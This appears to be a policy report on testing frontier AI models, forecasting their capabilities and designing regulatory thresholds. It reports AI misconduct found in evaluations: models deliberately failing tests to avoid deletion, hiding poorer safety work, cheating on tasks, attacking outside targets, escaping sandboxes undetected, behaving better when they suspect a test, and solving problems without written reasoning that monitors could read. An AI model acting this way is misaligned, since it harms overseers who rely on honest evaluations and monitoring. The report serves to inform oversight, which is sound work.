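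With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples. A regulator who had tested the model only by asking it questions would have wrongly concluded that it wouldn't attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, why not.

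| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
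| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. That is more reassuring, but newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were being tested, which may have affected their behaviour. Even if it did not, a clean record in 100 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

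### How a dangerous model can pass

Testers can fail to bring out a model's full abilities, a problem known as under-elicitation, for example by giving it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. They can also make too few attempts. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at an attack, a tester who tries once will miss the danger 95 times out of 100. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and a criminal may well make that many. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that its 8% might have been higher in longer tests.

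A model may also do badly on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done poorer work on some safety research without disclosing it. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the testers have looked for signs that the model was holding back.

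Sometimes a test is broken. UK AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. No one could have judged the model's skill from the score alone. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's progress. If one model scores 98% on an exam and its successor scores 99%, the successor may be far better at problems harder than any in the exam. A developer could truthfully report "no significant increase" in scores when the increase in ability was large. Methods for monitoring models can become outdated too. Many rely on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which is useful only if the model needs to write it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK institute's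 research, says that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that research, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

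A developer can also change a model after the test. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. About a month later, a newer version completed it in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each time, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. A regulator relying on the first result would have underestimated the model that customers or staff were using a month later.

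Short tests miss behaviour that takes longer to appear. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. It argues for releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission repeatedly. This is sensible, although monitoring internal use means that the developer's own staff and systems are the first exposed to any problem.

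A test's description can also make the test sound broader than it was. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview on April 7. Three days later, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass the test and then behave differently in use. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the rate of awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models. He also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a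 correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

By late 2026 the figures were much higher. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

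In a worst case, a model would misbehave in 1% of ordinary uses but behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and it would suspect 96% of tests. Only 40 of 1,000 tests would then measure its ordinary behaviour, and it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing all 1,000. If it did, a reviewer who counted every test would calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. Counting only the 40 tests gives a limit of 7.5%, which is 25 times as high.

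Mythos 5.2 may be far from this case, since a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway. The useful measurement is how much its behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a simple experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The task tempted the model to cheat, and one version of the instructions began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a regulator could require developers to run the same comparison on a larger scale.

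Anthropic researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without this information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

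Reading what a model writes is not a reliable way to detect whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS cites testing by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A reviewer who counted only the disclosures would have thought that test awareness was falling when it had risen.

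This is why the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of samples, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. The institute's scenarios cannot separate the two explanations. Until an experiment does, a regulator should not accept the lower rate as proof that training has solved the problem.

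### How a test can raise a false alarm

Evaluators deliberately set up capability tests to favor the model. They turn off its filters, give it tools and sometimes start it inside the network it is supposed to attack. A simulated company may also have no security staff to notice an intruder. These choices make sense for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, but the results don't predict whether real attacks would succeed.

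Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 60% of attempts. Suppose also that in real use an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the developer's filters and a 20% chance of gaining the first foothold, which the testers supplied, and that defenders miss 25% of intrusions. If these chances are independent, the real success rate is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.3%. The test score would be accurate, but a typical attempt would pose little danger. At 10,000 attempts a year, there would still be an average of 30 successful attacks.

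The meaning of a percentage also depends on which runs it includes. The UK institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But 凤凰网科技 notes that this leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Undetected escapes were about 16% of all runs. The 16% figure is more useful for assessing what happens when somebody simply asks for an escape, and the 45% figure for assessing the risk from an attacker who has found a way to stop the refusals.

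Models that recognize a simulation can also behave worse in it than they would in reality. In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated, so some of its attacks may have been moves in what it took to be a game. But the attacks were still outside its instructions, and a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had been operating on the open internet after testers told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. These incidents seem to support Järviniemi and colleagues' recommendation to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

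Whether a result is a false alarm depends on how people will use the model. A test without filters is weak evidence about the risk from customers using a well-protected service, but much stronger evidence about the risk from internal use and stolen copies, where the filters may be missing. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its July incident, warning that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from the misuse of public models. When judging a public release, a regulator can reasonably accept strong safeguards as an answer to a high score and still ask what protects the company's internal systems.

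### What to ask about a result

A reviewer should first ask who ran the test. Developers know their models best but also have the most to gain from a good result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that companies' published information on how well outsiders can monitor their models' reasoning comes largely from their own evaluations. It recommends repeating an audit across developers, with deeper access.

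How much a test result proves also depends on what access the testers had. For its follow-up, the UK institute could read the models' full reasoning and turn off their cyber filters. Someone using the public product could have done neither, and might have mistaken a blocked request for a model's inability to do the task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what assessors working inside a company could check, including whether its filters for internal use catch misuse and how reliably its monitors detect deception.

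The company should also report how many attempts the testers made, how many hours they spent and how much computing power the model had. If the model's success rate was still rising when the testing budget ran out, the final score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Testers should decide what counts as failure before they start. In the institute's scenarios, all eight models frequently investigated an outside target, seven at least sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six tried to deliver one. A developer that chose its definition after seeing the results could report either that GPT-5.5 failed or that it had a perfect record.

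The final question is whether anyone has repeated the test. Anthropic and the UK institute both analysed the July transcripts, and the institute is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Several teams reading the same transcripts can catch misreadings, but only new runs in new scenarios can show whether the model would do the same thing again.

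## Forecasting what models will be able to do when rules take effect

A new law applies mostly to models that nobody has trained yet, and even a well-run test can't measure those. If a legislature writes rules for the models it has just seen tested, developers may have replaced all those models by the time the rules take effect.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time from a decision to regulate until the rule binds anyone. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal.

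If a measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the lead time by a factor of:

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Over 18 months, a measure that doubles every six months grows 8-fold, one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold, and one that doubles every three months grows 64-fold.

| Lead time | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
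|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| 52 months | about 400 times | about 8,200 times | about 165,000 times |

The bottom row is only illustrative, since few trends stay steady for that long. Still, the table shows that people who disagree about the doubling time expect roughly the same models after three months, while their forecasts for 52 months differ by a factor of about 400. Shortening the lead time may therefore help a legislature more than improving its forecasts.

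### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, developed by METR. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

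METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against some common misreadings of a model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. It does not mean that the model works on its own for two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, and is not 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

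The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over 18 months, these rates imply growth of about 7, 18 and 71 times. The growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

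ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. So METR's data are a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how capable they are. This is a problem for lawmakers, because a threshold in a law has to refer to a particular level of ability.

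The January task set also has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three a robust measurement.

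If the horizon grew 23-fold, the 11.3-hour estimate would become about 256 hours, or a little over six working weeks, and the 71-hour estimate would become about 40 working weeks. The two forecasts use the same model and trend, and differ only in how the testers treated cheating.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but they remained weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

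### When steady progress looks sudden

Extending a trend works best when the quantity changes smoothly, but success rates on long tasks often don't. Suppose a cyberattack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds at the attack only 4% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it succeeds 74% of the time. Someone who tracked only completed attacks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

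The UK AI Security Institute's results in 2026 followed this pattern. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. A newer version did the same to a second network about a month later. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published on December 1, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The testers had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

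The models faced no active defenders, had their safeguards switched off and, because of a setup error, started with extra access. But the result still shows how quickly a test can go from impossible to routine. A rule adopted in April 2026 with an 18-month lead time would not take effect until October 2027, whereas models compromised the institute's hardest network within about eight months.

### Surveys, tournaments and scoring

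Forecasters can also survey experts, who know the subject but may have little practice estimating probabilities. Another option is a forecasting tournament, in which many people answer precise questions. Organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known, which helps them find out who forecasts well.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose there are five AI benchmarks, and a model will beat exactly one of them this year. Alice gives each a 20% chance. Bob gives the right one 60% and each of the others 10%. Both expect one success, but Bob's forecast is far more useful to a regulator deciding where to prepare.

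The Brier score captures the difference. For each question, it takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it and averages the results. Lower scores are better:

Alice: (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.16

Bob: (0.4² + 4 × 0.1²) ÷ 5 = 0.04

Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the score squares each gap, it punishes confident mistakes heavily.

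In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected 2035 and the median expert 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84.

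The institute's 2025 review of the tournament found similar errors on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably caused all four errors, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

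Experts in the institute's later surveys also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Those in its biological risk survey expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute launched in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

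### Whether forecasters err in one direction

People who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress, even over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a median forecast that the best model's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already at about 12 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes.

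Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that there were reasonable arguments in 2025 for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than two and a half hours. The scenario *AI 2027* forecast that models would score 85% on a standard coding benchmark by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the best score was then 75%.

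Forecasters are also more likely to overestimate AI when they use test results to predict how it will perform at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress on three measures but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can readily train models in those fields because answers are easy to check automatically.

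These cases are not a random sample, since people are more likely to write about a forecast that surprised them. Still, experts and superforecasters asked years in advance have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly test scores would rise. Lawmakers should probably assume that models will pass a given technical test earlier than the median forecast, but not that they will transform the economy just as early.

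### The revisions of November 2026

A scenario model simulates AI progress from assumptions about researchers, computing power and automation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses one to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI.

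In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought it likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

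The AI Futures Project's main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They rightly doubted the model after such an unlikely result, but could not settle on what had gone wrong with it.

They then tried several other methods. Keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup gave a median date of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in models' judgement about which experiments to run gave July or September 2027. Extending what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028.

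This agreement is only partly reassuring, because several of the methods depend on METR's rough estimate of a doubling. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Applied on a multiplicative scale, that share means AI contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, to a doubling. If the speedup was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's factor would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. It also cites a simpler METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

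A law passed in December 2026 with an 18-month lead time would take effect in June 2028. AI would probably have replaced human researchers at the leading companies by then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast, though regulators would still have several years under the simpler METR forecast. Neither forecast is certain enough to justify a law that works only if that forecast is right.

### AI systems as forecasters

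Governments may soon get some of their forecasts from AI. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also compares teams of bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

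An agency with few staff could use such systems to produce hundreds of forecasts and update them daily. But their record comes mostly from questions settled within months, which is weak evidence of accuracy over an 18-month lead time. The agency would also rely on models made by the companies it oversees to predict how soon those companies would need stricter rules. It should at least use models from several developers and keep a record of each model's forecasting scores.

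### Why harms are harder to forecast

Researchers can check forecasts of models' abilities fairly quickly by testing the next model. Forecasts of harm are harder to check because harm also depends on what attackers, defenders and governments do, and the worst harms are so rare that even a good forecast may go unconfirmed for decades.

In the biological risk survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the team of virologists. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence about which rate was right, despite the fivefold difference in risk.

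A good record on short-term questions may not help much in judging long-term risks either. In its review of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on questions already settled and their views about existential risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The results so far do not show which group is closer to the truth. Lawmakers can reasonably use forecasts to decide when to expect an ability, but should leave more room for error when estimating how much damage it will do.

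### Duties that start when a model reaches a threshold

A law can tie duties to what models can do instead of to a date. For instance, a company might have to add safeguards once any of its models, including internal ones, can break into a hardened network without help. If progress is slow, the duty starts later. The Institute for Progress proposes such "if-then" thresholds for automated AI research. It argues that people with different forecasts could agree on them, since someone who doubts that AI will ever reach a threshold gives up little by accepting it. Companies would still have to pay to test whether their models have reached the thresholds.

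The threshold has to be low enough to allow time to respond. Suppose that a 100-hour horizon would be dangerous without new safeguards, that the horizon doubles every four months, and that companies need six months to install the safeguards:

100 × 2^(−6/4) = 35 hours

If the regulator tests models only every three months, a model might pass the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Allowing for that delay lowers the threshold to 21 hours.

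The law also has to define the measurement. If a duty began at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual treatment of cheating but covered under either alternative. The law could specify a treatment in advance, or require further tests whenever the choice of treatment changes whether a model is covered.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI ability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large improvement in ability, or a large rise a small one. Lawmakers should therefore be wary of rules based on a fixed rise in a benchmark score. A concrete achievement, such as completing a particular kind of attack, is easier to interpret.

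Tests become outdated as models improve, so someone needs the power to replace them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold, whereas in California the Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature has to make them. If models' capabilities double every four months, they increase 8-fold between annual reviews but about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Some legislators will worry that a regulator with this power could expand its own authority or give in to lobbying. They could let it change tests and thresholds within limits set by the law, and have each change lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. A review date for the whole law would also force legislators to reconsider rules that had become useless.

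### Measuring the automation of AI research

The forecasts for 2027 depend mostly on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and only the companies have good data on that. Staff surveys are easy to run, but METR found in earlier research that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of their own productivity.

Experiments are more reliable but narrower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from one model to the next on a single task, not across a company's whole research programme.

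Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and suggest four that companies could report to governments in confidence:

- how much they use AI to make high-stakes decisions;
- how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions or controls;
- how they divide their computing power;
- what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computers, instead of staff.

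Suppose a company spends $7 billion on computing and $3 billion on researchers in one year, then $17 billion and $3 billion in the next. The capital share, here computing's share of the total, rises from 70% to 85%. This could mean that AI is doing more of the research, or only that the company needed more chips to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. If the company let AI make more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in the AI's work, a regulator would have good reason to ask questions, whatever caused the higher spending.

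They also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on new abilities. A regulator would worry less if both doubled in speed than if only the work on abilities did.

### Triggers that come too late

Some critics think even a well-designed trigger will come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that nobody may be able to recognize the point of no return when AI reaches it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, a government cannot easily prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop such models before anyone trains them.

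This objection is strong against triggers based only on tests of finished models, but weaker against triggers that apply during training. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that developers can track while a model is training.

### The perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

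Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

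OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

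According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is catching up and may not last. Other measures of ability did not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which perplexity doesn't capture.

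Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

The most important problem with perplexity is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good work. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the perplexity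 graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would barely have reflected the arrival of reasoning models.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the score worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet would predict ordinary text badly. Even scores that no one has manipulated are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 100, splitting it into 50 tokens gives a loss per token of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while splitting it into 40 gives a loss per token of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring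 loss per character, on text that it kept secret.

A limit that covers only pre-training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because a model may learn to earn rewards in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

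Kaplan would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, of its ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger system, though less than other ways of slowing development. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, since any limit would favour whichever developer gained least from the stage of training it restricted.

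The objections to using perplexity as the only trigger are convincing, but it could still serve as an early warning. Developers can measure it during pre-training and use it to predict how capable the model will be afterwards. A law could require them to tell the regulator when a run's perplexity reached a set level, which would give the regulator time to prepare tests before reinforcement learning was complete.

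## Weighing benefits against possible harms

Officials may learn from a forecast that a dangerous ability is coming, but they still have to decide whether a model with that ability is worth the danger. If they hold the model back, people lose whatever it would have done for them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was an attempt to write this comparison into law.

### The test in the FRONTIER Act

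Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's safeguards are adequate if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill calls this standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), licensed verifiers would use it to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

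The definition does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer could include its own profits or the gains of customers abroad. The definition also sets no time period for comparing benefits and harms. This matters because a new medicine developed with a model might take ten years to reach patients, while criminals could misuse the model on the day it is released.

The bill also counts benefits more broadly than harms. When a model helps somebody build a weapon, the bill counts only help that is not publicly available. It sets no such limit on benefits, so a company could claim credit for everything its model does well, including things that older models already do. Harms count only if a single incident reaches the bill's threshold for a catastrophe.

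A model can also pass a cost-benefit test while its developer ignores a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and $5 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $100 million safeguard would prevent $4 billion of that harm. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed its expected harm.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill left AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis themselves, although they have a strong incentive to release risky models. A verifier would check the company's safeguards, but the company would normally decide whether to release the model. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to have the government set binding safety standards instead.

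It is unclear whether Trahan's revised bill keeps the test. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision has no binding federal safety standards, but do not say how its verifiers would weigh benefits. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Under either bill, someone would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, using methods that come mostly from other kinds of regulation.

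### How regulators compare costs and benefits

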